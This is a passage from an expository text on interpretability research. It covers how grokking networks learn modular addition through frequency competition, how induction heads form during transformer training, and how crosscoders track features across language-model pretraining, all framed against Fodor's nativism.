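He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, explain where the frequencies come from. They used a simpler network with two layers, 512 hidden units and p = 23. Each hidden unit has 23 input weights, one for each number, and 23 output weights, one for each candidate answer. Given x and y, the unit sums its input weights for them, replaces a negative total with zero, and multiplies the result by each of its output weights.

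After training, each unit's weights follow a cosine wave with a single frequency k:

input weight for j = A · cos(2πkj/23 + φ)
output weight for j = B · cos(2πkj/23 + ψ)

A and B are the magnitudes of the two waves, and φ and ψ are their phases, which determine where the peaks fall. In every unit, the output phase ψ is twice the input phase φ. Together the 512 units cover all 11 possible frequencies, and the phases within each frequency are spread evenly around the circle.

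A single unit gives a noisy answer, but adding many units with different phases cancels much of the noise. For units that square their totals, which are easier to analyze, He and colleagues calculated that the remaining score of candidate j is proportional to −1, plus p/2 if j is the right answer, plus p/4 if j is the remainder of 2x or 2y when divided by p. For 3 + 5 with p = 7, this gives 2.5 for the right answer, 0.75 for the two false peaks at 6 and 3, and −1 for the rest. The false peaks do no harm once the weights are large enough to make the gap between them and the right answer decisive.

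The random initial weights show none of this order. One can still write each unit's initial input weights as a constant plus 11 waves, one for each frequency, and do the same for its output weights. Each frequency k then has its own A, B, φ and ψ in that unit. Its misalignment, D = 2φ − ψ, measures how far its phases are from the relation ψ = 2φ found in the trained network.

While the weights are still small, the network gives almost the same score to every candidate. He and colleagues show that at this stage the hidden units do not influence one another, and neither do the frequencies within a unit. Each frequency changes according to its own equations:

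dA/dt ≈ 2p · AB · cos D
dB/dt ≈ p · A² · cos D
dD/dt ≈ −p · (4B − A²/B) · sin D

Under the third equation, the misalignment shrinks toward zero. Under the first two, a well-aligned frequency grows, and one that is more than 90° out of alignment shrinks until its misalignment falls below 90°. Larger magnitudes speed up both growth and alignment, so a small lead widens quickly. Suppose two frequencies in the same unit are perfectly aligned, and one starts 20% larger. By the time the larger one has grown a hundredfold, the other has grown less than sixfold.

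Eventually one frequency dominates the unit. He and colleagues prove that if all the frequencies start with equal magnitudes, the one with the smallest misalignment almost always dominates. In their experiments with ordinary random weights, the dominant frequency typically started with a fairly large magnitude and a small misalignment. They call this a lottery ticket mechanism, after an older hypothesis that random networks contain small subnetworks set up from the start to do well.

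The proofs assume that each neuron squares its total input, that the initial weights are very small, and that the network trains on the complete table. Assuming squaring seems harmless for the finished network. When He and colleagues replaced the activation function in a trained network with squaring or the absolute value, accuracy remained perfect, but cubing reduced it to chance. Squaring only approximates the training process, because with the original function a little of the growth goes into multiples of the winning frequency.

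### From memorizing to generalizing

To study grokking, He and colleagues held back a quarter of the table and added strong weight decay. The competition between frequencies still took place, but in three stages:

- **Memorization.** For roughly the first 2,200 steps, training mostly reduces the loss. All the frequencies in a unit grow, at different speeds, so a leading frequency emerges among a good deal of noise. The network reaches 100% on the training pairs and about 70% on the test pairs. But all of its successes on the test are mirror images of training pairs, such as 5 + 3 when it has seen 3 + 5. It gets none of the truly new sums right.
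- **First generalization stage.** The loss continues to push the weights up, while weight decay prunes the weaker frequencies in each unit. The test loss falls sharply.
- **Second generalization stage.** From around step 10,000 the training loss is close to zero, and weight decay is the main remaining force. The weights shrink and the last errors slowly disappear.

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) give a more general explanation in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*. They propose that a network that groks starts in the lazy regime, where it fits the training examples using its initial features. Those features are poorly suited to the task, so the network generalizes poorly until the features begin to change.

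The main evidence is that changing only α, the output scale that makes training lazier as it grows, was enough to control grokking. In the transformer that Nanda and colleagues had used, a higher α lengthened the delay before generalization, and a low enough α eliminated it because useful features formed right away.

The role of weight decay is less settled. The networks of Nanda and colleagues grokked only with weight decay or another form of regularization. But Kumar and colleagues obtained grokking on modular addition with plain gradient descent and no weight decay, in a network whose weights grew during training. They suggest that weight decay may help by pushing a network out of the lazy regime. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) formally describes the process as a quick approach to the lazy solution followed by a slow drift toward one with learned features. In this account,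 weight decay can trigger or speed up the change. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes the causal link between the size of the weights and delayed generalization as unclear.

If Kumar and colleagues are right, a network that groks first adjusts its confidence in representations it already has, as Fodor thought all learners do, and then acquires new ones when that isn't enough. The two phases probably overlap, since many units in the experiment by He and colleagues already had a recognizable leading frequency at the end of memorization.

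Kumar and colleagues also found that starting with better features can be a disadvantage. In a simpler task, learning a quadratic function, initial features that matched the target poorly led to a longer delay but a lower final error, because the network was forced to learn better features.

### Whether the frequencies were there from the start

According to He and colleagues, every hidden unit contains all 11 frequencies at initialization. A nativist could argue that training therefore only selects one of them in each unit.

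That description is accurate, but it would be equally accurate for any list of 23 numbers, such as the last digits of 23 telephone numbers. Eleven waves, each with an adjustable magnitude and phase, plus one constant give 23 adjustable numbers, which is exactly enough to reproduce any such list. The list could also be built from 23 square waves, or from any other complete set of 23 independent patterns, so if the frequencies were innate in this sense, all of those patterns would be innate too.

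In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) describe a seemingly stronger sense in which a circle is present before training. They studied networks with trainable embeddings, mostly with p = 59. If the embeddings have at least p dimensions, a linear map can almost surely extract a perfect circle from their random initial values.

However, the proof works by counting equations and unknowns, so it applies to any target arrangement, not only a circle. A linear map could also extract a spiral, or the numbers in alphabetical order of their English names. Since a probe can find any arrangement in the random embeddings, finding a circle is no reason to think the embeddings contained a circle in particular.

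A network can learn modular arithmetic without forming circles in its embeddings, because its later layers can work with random embeddings. When Ding and colleagues froze such embeddings and trained only the later layers, test loss fell sharply once the embeddings had more than p dimensions. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) also reports grokking with frozen random embeddings.

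The waves have a special role in the analysis by He and colleagues because of the task. Shifting x up by one and y down by one leaves their sum unchanged, and this regularity in the addition table lets each frequency grow independently of the others. If we described the same initial weights as a sum of other patterns, those patterns would generally mix as soon as training began.

*The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) kept the architecture and settings of Nanda and colleagues but replaced addition with multiplication. The network again learned circles, but with the numbers in a different order. For example, when p = 7, the successive powers of 3, starting from 3⁰, have remainders 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. Two numbers can be multiplied by adding their exponents. Since 3 is 3¹ and 5 has the same remainder as 3⁵, their product has the same remainder as 3⁶, which is 1. If the numbers are placed around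 a circle in the order 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, multiplying by any one of them rotates the circle by a fixed number of places.

Nguyen's network, for p = 113, had likewise placed the numbers 1 to 112 around its circles in order of their exponents. When Nguyen analyzed the embeddings with the numbers in their usual order, no frequency stood out. With the numbers ordered by exponent, four frequencies stood out, and 496 of the 512 hidden units were each tuned almost entirely to one frequency. The earlier study with frozen embeddings had used the usual order and concluded that multiplication involves all frequencies equally. Researchers who look for the wrong pattern can easily miss a learned feature or mistake noise for one.

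Changing the data changed what the circles represent, which counts against triggering by the test proposed earlier. A nativist can answer that both circular orders were innate and each table triggered its own. But the symbols are arbitrary. Power and colleagues note that a network cannot distinguish multiplication modulo p, with zero left out, from addition modulo p − 1, because the two tables differ only in the names of the symbols. An experimenter could rename the symbols in any way, and the network would learn a matching circle. For 112 symbols, about 10¹⁸⁰ circular orders would have to be innate. Calling them all innate would only mean that some setting of the weights would produce each of them.

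### What the random start does decide

Initialization affects which frequencies the trained network uses. Nanda and colleagues trained five networks that differed only in their random seed. All five learned the same algorithm, but one used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and another used 40, 44 and 53.

Ding and colleagues could partly predict such outcomes from the initial embeddings. The stronger a frequency was in them, the more often it survived training, with a correlation of 0.85. They confirmed that the link was causal by editing the embeddings before training. A frequency made much stronger than the rest nearly always survived, and one made much weaker rarely did. But when they made two frequencies strong and reduced all others almost to zero, the strongest always survived, while one of the reduced frequencies sometimes survived instead of the second strongest.

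The training data provide no evidence for one frequency over another. When p is prime, multiplying every number by the same constant can turn any frequency into any other while keeping the full addition table valid. The competition within a hidden unit starts with a fixed list of candidate frequencies and ends with a winner, but it is a poor example of hypothesis testing because chance determines the winner.

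Whichever frequencies the network ends up using, the data determine that adding a given number turns every point on a circle by the same angle. The data also determine whether a circle is the right structure at all. *A Toy Model of Universality* describes networks trained on tables that combine permutations instead of numbers. These networks represent each symbol by a matrix and multiply matrices instead of adding angles. The architecture also matters, for example to whether the network develops the Clock or the Pizza.

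A defender of Fodor may still deny that any of these features is primitive. This is plausible for the features that represent the sum, such as cos(w(a + b)), because the network computes them from the cosines and sines of a and b. It is harder to defend for the circles in the embeddings. One could call each coordinate a compound of "is 0", "is 1" and so on, because it is a weighted sum of the p input entries that the designers supplied. But every function of the input symbol is such a sum, so by this standard the input code alone rules out new primitives in the embeddings, whatever the network learns.

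## Induction heads: a copying mechanism that forms abruptly in transformers

Researchers trained networks on modular addition because it is simple enough to analyze completely, but induction heads form in ordinary language models, early in training and usually quite suddenly. They copy earlier text. If A was followed by B and A appears again, an induction head raises the probability the model gives to B coming next. Induction heads remain a standard example in the field, and *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), uses them as a case study in three chapters.

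### Attention and the two-step circuit

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each position in the text. Every layer adds its results to these lists, so later layers can use what earlier layers computed. Attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head multiplies the list by three learned matrices to get a query q, a key k and a value v. The weight that position t gives to position i depends on how well the query at t matches the key at i:

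weight(t, i) = exp(q_t · k_i) / Σ_j exp(q_t · k_j)

The sum covers position t and everything before it. The head's output at t is the average of the values, weighted in this way.

An induction circuit needs two heads in different layers. Take the sequence A B C A, where the letters stand for any tokens. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head gives almost all its weight to the position just before and copies that token's identity forward:

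| Position | Token | Added by the previous-token head |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | nothing |
| 2 | B | "preceded by A" |
| 3 | C | "preceded by B" |
| 4 | A | "preceded by C" |

In the later layer, the induction head computes its query at position 4 from the current token, A, and its keys from the added tags. Only position 2 has the tag "preceded by A". If position 2 scores 4 and the other three positions score 0, position 2 receives e⁴/(e⁴ + 3), or about 95% of the attention weight. The value at position 2 encodes the token there, B, so the head copies B to the output.

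The circuit works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred together in training. Researchers therefore test for induction heads by giving the model a random sequence of tokens followed by the same sequence again. During the repeat, an induction head attends strongly to the token that came next the first time and makes the model more likely to predict it.

### The change early in training

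*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) examined 34 transformers during training. It measured in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier parts of a text to predict later parts, by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token than at the 50th. In models with more than one layer, most of this ability appeared between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. The difference in loss rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 and then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th.

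Induction heads formed in the same period. The training loss also had a small bump, where it fell more steeply than before or after. One-layer models had no bump, no induction heads and little in-context learning.

The change made some predictions worse. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became better at completing "The Dursleys", which occurs several times. But they became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

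The timing alone does not show that induction heads cause the improvement. Olsson and colleagues point out that the models may at that moment learn to combine layers in general, which would make induction heads and other mechanisms possible together. They tested the connection by changing the architecture. In their "smeared key" models, each head mixes the key at every position with the key before it:

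new k_j = s · k_j + (1 − s) · k_(j−1)

Training sets the number s, between 0 and 1, for each head. A key can now contain information about the preceding token without relying on an earlier head. With this change, one-layer models did develop in-context learning, and deeper models developed it sooner.

They also removed individual heads from trained models. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated nearly all in-context learning. They did not run this test on their largest models, but *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar one on a task with artificial token sequences. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and a model with 3 billion did much worse. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference. It is less certain that induction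 heads explain most in-context learning on ordinary text, since some researchers attribute the ability to learn tasks from examples to a different set of heads.

### Gradual growth behind a sudden improvement

As with sparse parity and modular addition, gradual changes inside the network precede the sudden improvement. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, investigated this by intervening during training. They gave a two-layer transformer two images, each followed by a label, then repeated one of the images and trained the network to supply its label. Labels changed at random between sequences, so memorizing them was useless. For a long time the network guessed one of the two labels it had just seen and was right half the time. Its accuracy then rose quickly to almost 100%, and it also did well on kinds of image not in the training data.

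Singh and colleagues identified three parts that have to develop: copying information forward from the previous token, matching the query to the right key, and copying the label to the output. They trained new networks in which some parts worked perfectly from the start, a method they call clamping. The loss fell smoothly, without a plateau, when the network only had to learn to copy the label, and nearly as smoothly when it only had to learn the matching. The plateau and sudden drop came back when the network had to learn two of the parts together.

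A simplified version of their mathematical model explains why. Suppose the output depends on the product of three numbers, a, b and c, and the loss is ½(1 − abc)². Under gradient descent, a grows at the rate bc(1 − abc). If all three numbers start at 0.1, that rate is about 0.01, but if b and c are already 1, it is 0.9. When the three grow together from 0.1 to 0.9, the first half of that growth, to 0.5, takes about 8.1 units of time, and the loss falls only from 0.50 to 0.38. The second half takes 1.4 units, and the loss drops to 0.04.

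Adding more kinds of image to the data slowed the matching but not the copying, and adding more labels slowed the copying but not the matching.

All eight heads in the second layer became induction heads to some degree. Removing the strongest reduced accuracy by about one percentage point, and that head alone could reach 98%. When Singh and colleagues switched off seven of the eight throughout training, whichever head remained always learned the task, though some heads learned it sooner than others because of their random initial weights.

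Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) show in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that an induction head can form without starting from random features. Their simplified transformer sees N pairs of an item and a label, followed by one of the items, and must give that item's label. If the items are vectors of length 64, the network has 114,688 weights. They prove that 19 numbers are enough to describe all the weights throughout training, whatever the length of the vectors. The proof assumes that every weight starts at zero, that each update averages over all possible data, and that the data have no preferred direction.

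In the experiments, only three of the 19 numbers became large, one for each step of the induction circuit. A network that could change only those three learned the task in nearly the same way, and slightly faster.

The three develop in a fixed order. Before training, each position in both layers averages evenly over itself and all earlier positions. That average includes the correct label, so the network first learns to pass it to the output. The second layer can then start to learn the matching because the untrained first layer provides a weak clue. An item at position 3 makes up a quarter of the first layer's average at its own label, in position 4, but only a sixth of the average at the next label, in position 6. Once the second layer uses this difference, the first layer quickly learns to attend to the previous position. In a slightly simplified case, Muşat and colleagues prove that the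 total time grows with the square of N, so twice as many pairs take about four times as long.

The architecture supplies the averages and limits each position to information from itself and earlier positions. Together, these contain some information about which label belongs to which item, so the circuit does not have to start from a lucky arrangement of random weights.

### What determines the timing

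The window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens does not apply to every model. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that two training settings predict the onset. If B is the number of passages in each update and C is the length of a passage in tokens, induction heads begin to form after about this many tokens:

N ≈ 574,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

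For passages of 1,024 tokens, the formula predicts onset after 46 million tokens with 16 passages per update and after 407 million with 512. The larger batches need more text but fewer updates, about 780 instead of 2,800. Predicted and observed onsets had a correlation of 0.986 in models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference.

When more passages in the text contained a repeated pair of tokens, the induction heads became stronger but did not clearly form earlier. When only 30% of passages contained one, no induction heads formed. Further experiments by Aoyama and colleagues suggest that the most important factors are how often pairs recur and how reliably the second token follows when the first recurs.

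Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, traced induction heads in small Pythia models back to individual training passages. They estimated how much each passage contributed to a head, then repeated part of the training with some passages removed or duplicated. Removing the most influential passages, at most 10% of the total, delayed the heads' formation, and duplicating those passages sped it up. Doing the same with random passages had little effect. Many of the influential passages were highly repetitive, such as XML, LaTeX and database rows. Some were meaningless strings in which the same few letters recurred.

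The same interventions moved in-context learning in the same direction. This is further evidence that in-context learning depends on induction heads, though Chen and colleagues acknowledge that both could still have a hidden common cause.

Influential passages were spread evenly through the period studied, and passages from before or after the transition worked as well as those seen during it, so no particular set seems to be essential. In the smallest model, Chen and colleagues blocked learning from a random 95% of the examples in the window, and the induction scores still rose noticeably. They conclude that the heads develop through steady accumulation, which repetitive text speeds up.

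A nativist could take this as evidence of triggering. A little exposure seems to be enough, and changing the data altered when the heads formed or how strong they became, but not what they did. By the test proposed at the start, induction heads fit triggering better than the circles in modular addition, whose order followed the data.

But 5% of the data is still a lot, because Pythia models process about two million tokens in each update, and about 100,000 of them would still contribute. Triggering also doesn't explain why repetitive text in particular should produce a mechanism for continuing repetitions. This is Fodor's doorknob problem again, and learning from evidence would solve it here too, because copying reduces the loss only when text repeats.

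### Stages of development and the local learning coefficient

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for stages in training without first choosing a mechanism to track. They used the local learning coefficient, which measures how precisely the weights must be set to keep the loss low.

The coefficient is the exponent λ that describes how quickly the set of nearby weight settings with loss within ε of the minimum shrinks as ε gets smaller. For small ε, the volume of this set is roughly proportional to ε^λ. With one weight w and a loss of w², the acceptable range of w is proportional to ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, it is flatter around the minimum and λ is 1/4. Making ε 10,000 times smaller shrinks the range 100-fold in the first case and only 10-fold in the second. A higher coefficient means that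 the weights need more precise values, so the coefficient also serves as a measure of the model's complexity.

The coefficient comes from singular learning theory, which deals with statistical models, including neural networks, whose weights can often change in some directions without affecting the fit. The theory describes an ideal Bayesian learner that has seen n examples. To a first approximation, this learner prefers the solution with the lowest value of

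n × loss + λ × log n

Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.10 and λ = 10, and a more complex one has a loss of 0.05 and λ = 50. The learner favors the simple solution up to about 7,100 examples and the complex one after that, so a gradual increase in data can produce a sudden switch. Real networks are trained by gradient descent rather than Bayesian learning, so for them this is an analogy that has to be tested.

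Hoogland and colleagues estimated the coefficient throughout the training of a two-layer language model with about three million parameters. They placed the boundaries between stages where the curve briefly leveled off, and then compared the stages with changes in the model:

| Training steps | Main change |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model predicts from the current token alone |
| 900–6,500 | It uses positions and learns common sequences of three or four tokens |
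| 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads develop |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads develop and in-context learning improves |

They found no significant change in a fifth stage. During the third stage, the coefficient fell, so the model became simpler by this measure just as it was building the circuit. They can't fully explain this. Unlike the progress measures of Nanda and colleagues, the method can detect a change without prior knowledge of the mechanism, but researchers still have to work out what changed.

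In the second stage, the heads that would later form the induction circuit were already beginning to use shared directions in the model's activations, but their interaction did not yet have a measurable effect on the model's outputs or attention patterns.

*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) reports a similar result in the one-billion-parameter Pythia model. The outputs of one head that later became an induction head grew about ten times as varied between 0.13 and 0.54 billion training tokens. At 1.07 billion tokens, the head still gave the correct position only about four times the weight it would get if attention were spread evenly. By 6.3 billion, it gave that position 172 times the even weight. The early change shows only that the head was specializing in some way, since heads with other functions also show it. Still, these results and the clamping experiments suggest that the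 internal changes behind an induction head start well before the sudden improvement. The final attention pattern does appear quickly, so a researcher who tracked only that pattern would date the new representation too late.

The stage of training also affects what a network gains from a given example. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied a small network that learns the properties of animals and plants. Giving more weight to "dog" helped the network learn about sparrows while it was separating animals from plants, but hurt once it began separating mammals from birds. Retraining without "dog" confirmed the pattern. In language models, they found that influence between tokens in induction patterns changed sharply around known transitions. These results are compatible with Chen and colleagues' finding that influential passages are spread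 evenly through the training data, because a passage's effect can depend on what the network has already learned without depending on where in the data the passage comes from.

### The same function in different heads

Xu found that the set of induction heads changes after the function first appears in training. The study covered three models with about a billion active parameters each (Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE). It counted a head as an induction head if the head gave the correct position at least 50 times the weight that position would get if attention were spread evenly. Of all the heads that met this threshold either when the function first appeared or at the end of training, only about a third met it at both points.

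OLMo only gained new induction heads, while the other two models also lost strong ones. The leading induction head in OLMoE fell from 165 times the even spread to 3 times.

Some heads that lost the induction pattern became attention sinks, which put most of their attention on the first token regardless of the text. This happened to three early induction heads in Pythia. Removing them when they first formed cut accuracy on a copying test by 10 percentage points, but removing them at the end of training made no difference.

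Other heads began to attend to the earlier occurrence of the current token instead of the token after it. At the end of training, one such head in OLMoE no longer counted as an induction head, but removing it still lowered accuracy by 3 points. This is a substantial drop, since the final models got only 4–5% of the test right. The result suggests that the working circuit can include more than the textbook pair of heads.

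Xu had only one training run of each model, so the details may not generalize. But the turnover complicates any attempt to trace a mechanism back to initialization. The function stays the same while its vehicle, in the philosophers' terms, changes, so researchers who follow the final induction heads backward can miss the heads that first performed that function.

### A new primitive or a new arrangement

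Much of an induction circuit looks like a new arrangement of existing parts. The tag "preceded by A" combines the identity of A with a position in the sequence, so it is a complex representation. The previous-token head is probably useful on its own in ordinary text, because knowing the last two tokens helps to predict the next one. In the language model studied by Hoogland and colleagues, attention to previous tokens started to rise while the model was learning common short sequences, before any induction heads formed. In the task used by Muşat and colleagues, knowing the previous token has no use outside the induction circuit, and the previous-token step develops last. Induction heads in language models may therefore partly reuse a component that developed for a simpler purpose.

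The relation "comes just before" is harder to classify. An untrained transformer has information about position, but no head that consistently attends one position back. Training creates such a head, which operates on representations rather than adding a new one for the network to combine with others. In Fodor's terms, it is closer to a rule of combination than to a concept. It could still matter for his 1975 argument about expressive power, because a new rule might let a system represent more with the same primitives.

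A defender of Fodor can answer that the real rules are the operations the designers built in: comparing queries with keys and averaging values. On this view, an induction head is written with those operations, as a new program is written in Python. The smeared-key experiment partly supports this answer. A single ordinary layer cannot carry out induction unless it is impractically wide, but a small change to the architecture makes it possible. The designers therefore determined whether the mechanism was expressible, but they did not supply the settings that make it work, which grow from zero under the influence of the data in the analysis by Muşat and colleagues.

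Induction heads are better evidence that training can build new mechanisms than that it can create new primitives. They relate tokens without needing a new representation of any particular token. Olsson and colleagues found that some heads that pass the copying test also respond when the earlier passage is only similar to the current one. Which passages count as similar depends on the features the model already has, and the induction circuit does not explain where those features came from.

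## Features followed through the pretraining of language models

The features that an induction head uses mostly form during pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. A model has many thousands of these features, and researchers would think to look for only a few of them.

Sparse autoencoders can find such features, but if a separate one is fitted to each checkpoint, entry 512 in one checkpoint's dictionary has no connection to entry 512 in the next. Matching the entries afterward is unreliable, because even dictionaries trained on the same activations contain some different features.

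### One dictionary for every checkpoint

A crosscoder avoids the matching problem by fitting one dictionary to all the checkpoints at once. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method to compare the layers of a model, or one model with another. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to follow a single model through training.

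They run the same text through every saved copy of the model and record the activations at one layer. Let a_t(x) be the activations for token x at checkpoint t. The encoder combines all the checkpoints into a single list of feature strengths:

f(x) = σ(Σ_t E_t · a_t(x) + b)

E_t is a matrix of learned weights for checkpoint t, b is a list of constants, and σ sets weak values to zero. The decoder then uses that one list to rebuild the activations of each checkpoint separately:

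â_t(x) = D_t · f(x) + c_t

Each column of D_t is the direction of one feature at checkpoint t, and c_t is another list of constants. A feature therefore has the same strength for a given token at every checkpoint, but a separate direction at each one.

As with a sparse autoencoder, training penalizes both errors and strong features, but here the penalty on strong features applies at each checkpoint and grows with the feature's strength times the length of its direction there. If a direction doesn't help rebuild the activations at some checkpoint, shrinking it toward zero reduces the penalty without increasing the error. Its length, the decoder norm, therefore serves as a measure of how strongly the feature is present at that checkpoint.

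For example, a feature in a layer with two units might have the vector (0, 0) at step 0, (0.3, 0.4) at step 1,000 and (0.8, −0.6) at the end of training. The norms are 0, 0.5 and 1. On a token where the feature has strength 2, it contributes (0.6, 0.8) to the activations at step 1,000 and (1.6, −1.2) at the end. The crosscoder represents this as one growing feature, although the last two vectors are perpendicular.

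To check the measure, Ge and colleagues trained a probe at each checkpoint to predict from the model's activations whether a given feature was active, then compared the probe's error with the feature's decoder norm. The average correlation was −0.867, so a feature was usually easier to read from the activations when its decoder norm was larger.

A norm near zero is harder to interpret. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compared a two-billion-parameter Gemma model with its chat version. In a crosscoder trained with the original penalty, 3,176 features appeared exclusive to the chat version, but most were not. In some cases the penalty had shrunk a direction to zero even though it made a small contribution to the base model. In others, different dictionary entries already covered the same information. A crosscoder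 that instead kept only a limited number of the strongest features active largely avoided both problems.

Ge and colleagues use a penalty that levels off for strong contributions, which should make such errors rarer. Their method could still miss a faint early version of a feature.

### Features present at step 0 and features that form later

Ge and colleagues studied two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They fitted crosscoders to a middle layer across 32 checkpoints from step 0 to step 143,000, including 20 from before step 10,000. The largest dictionary had 98,304 entries for the smaller model and 32,768 for the larger one.

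Some features already exist at step 0. Their norms drop suddenly around step 128, recover, and then decline gradually. These features mostly respond to individual tokens, as expected, since even random weights give each token its own pattern of activations. Sparse autoencoders also find features in untrained networks.

Most of the other features begin to form around step 1,000, after about two billion tokens or 0.7% of training, and peak at various points after that. The onset was the same in two other 160-million-parameter models with different random seeds, and similar in a GPT-2 model from Stanford. Fitting the crosscoder to different text, or to half as many checkpoints, made little difference. The first two layers of the small Pythia model were an exception, because most of their features date from initialization.

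The loss falls fastest before step 1,000, when few of these later features exist. Ge and colleagues propose that the model starts by learning how common each token is and which tokens tend to follow which. Its predictions approach those frequencies early, and the loss nears the lowest value that such statistics allow. To improve further, the model has to use more of the context. The timing fits this account, but Ge and colleagues did not test it by intervening in training.

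Ge and colleagues also estimated how much of the activation space the features take up. Models can store more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular, which is called superposition. The total space taken up by the features fell and then rose around the turning point, and eventually reached about 70% of the available dimensions in the smaller model. They interpret the dip as the initial features being squeezed together to make room for new ones.

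The directions of the later features also change around step 1,000. On average, a feature's direction before that point is nearly perpendicular to its direction afterward. After that it rotates slowly, and its final direction still clearly resembles the one it had just after the change. Two random directions in the smaller model's 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.04, so the early direction is almost no help in predicting the later one.

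These features barely exist before step 1,000, so their early directions may be mostly noise. This affects the comparison proposed at the start between the direction a probe finds at initialization and the direction the trained network relies on. If training had only amplified a faint version of each feature, the early and late directions should agree, but they do not.

Once formed, most features persisted for more than 60% of the 32 checkpoints. Since 21 of those checkpoints come at step 1,000 or later, these features lasted for nearly all the rest of training.

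Features that peak later tend to be somewhat more complex. Ge and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 rate the complexity of 100 randomly chosen later-forming features from 1 (a single word) to 5 (a theme that unites varied contexts). The correlation between the rating and the time of the peak was 0.309, so timing accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the ratings.

Some types of feature appear in a clearer order. In the larger model, features that respond to the previous token appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000, and induction features mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. This matches the order in the induction circuit, where the induction head depends on the previous-token head. But the induction features appeared late compared with induction heads, since a one-billion-parameter Pythia model had a strong induction head by about step 3,000. The two need not appear together,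 because a head moves information and a feature is part of that information.

Ge and colleagues also studied how features contribute to a grammatical task. To continue "The teachers near the desk" with "are", a model has to ignore "desk" and use the plural "teachers". Features for plural nouns formed first, followed by features that mark the end of the phrase between subject and verb. Removing a few dozen of the most important features disrupted performance, so the model was using them. During training, the largest contributor changed among three features that mark the intervening phrase or its end, much as induction moved from one head to another.

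### From single words to broader categories

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, found a similar division without a crosscoder. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the first checkpoint of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, then started the autoencoder for each later checkpoint from the previous one. Activations change little between neighboring checkpoints, so an entry in the autoencoder's dictionary can usually be followed from one checkpoint to the next.

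They distinguish token-level features, which respond mainly to one token, such as "century", from concept-level features, which respond to related tokens. One concept-level feature, for user authentication, is active on both "authentication" and "getRole()" in computer code. To see when a feature forms, they take the 25 examples that activate it most at the end of training and go back to earlier checkpoints:

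M(t) = (average similarity among the 25 examples at t) − (average similarity among random examples at t)

The similarity of two examples is the cosine between the model's activations for them. M is typically high from the start for token-level features, as expected when the examples all contain the same token. M generally starts low and rises smoothly for concept-level features. Features for variants of a word, such as "arrive" and "arrives", often fall in between.

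The measure works backward from the final features, so it misses any that disappeared during training. Xu and colleagues also found that a feature's direction often keeps drifting after its meaning has settled.

M shows whether examples have drawn together, but not whether the model does anything with the result. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, measured when features start to affect the output. They fitted crosscoders to pairs and triplets of checkpoints from three models with about a billion parameters each. For each feature, they estimated how much the model's preference for the correct verb would fall if the feature's strength were set to zero. They call this the indirect effect, IE, and compare checkpoints by each one's share of the total:

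RelIE_t = |IE_t| / Σ_s |IE_s|

Here are four features from a Pythia model, with their shares after one billion, four billion and 286 billion tokens:

| The feature responds to | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

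Features that matter early tend to be narrow, and several of the later ones cover whole grammatical classes. The model's accuracy rose from about 50% to above 90% by four billion tokens and then stayed level. The preposition feature became important only after that, so anyone tracking accuracy alone would have thought learning was over.

In BLOOM, a multilingual model, Bayazit and colleagues found features early in training that were tied to one language, such as a detector of main verbs that responded only in English. By the end of training, the features most important for agreement overlapped more between languages, especially those in Latin script, and less for Hindi and Arabic. It is unclear whether the shared features grow out of the single-language ones or replace them.

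People labeled these features by hand, and the effects are approximations based on gradients. The crosscoders also use the penalty that Minder and colleagues criticized. If the penalty shrinks a direction to zero at a checkpoint, that direction has no measurable effect there, so RelIE could date some features too late.

### Abrupt or gradual formation

Ge and colleagues measured the time from each feature's first appearance to its peak and found that formation ranged from abrupt to gradual. Xu and colleagues describe formation as mostly gradual. Bayazit and colleagues cannot determine how abrupt it was, because they chose a few checkpoints on either side of known changes and examined none in between.

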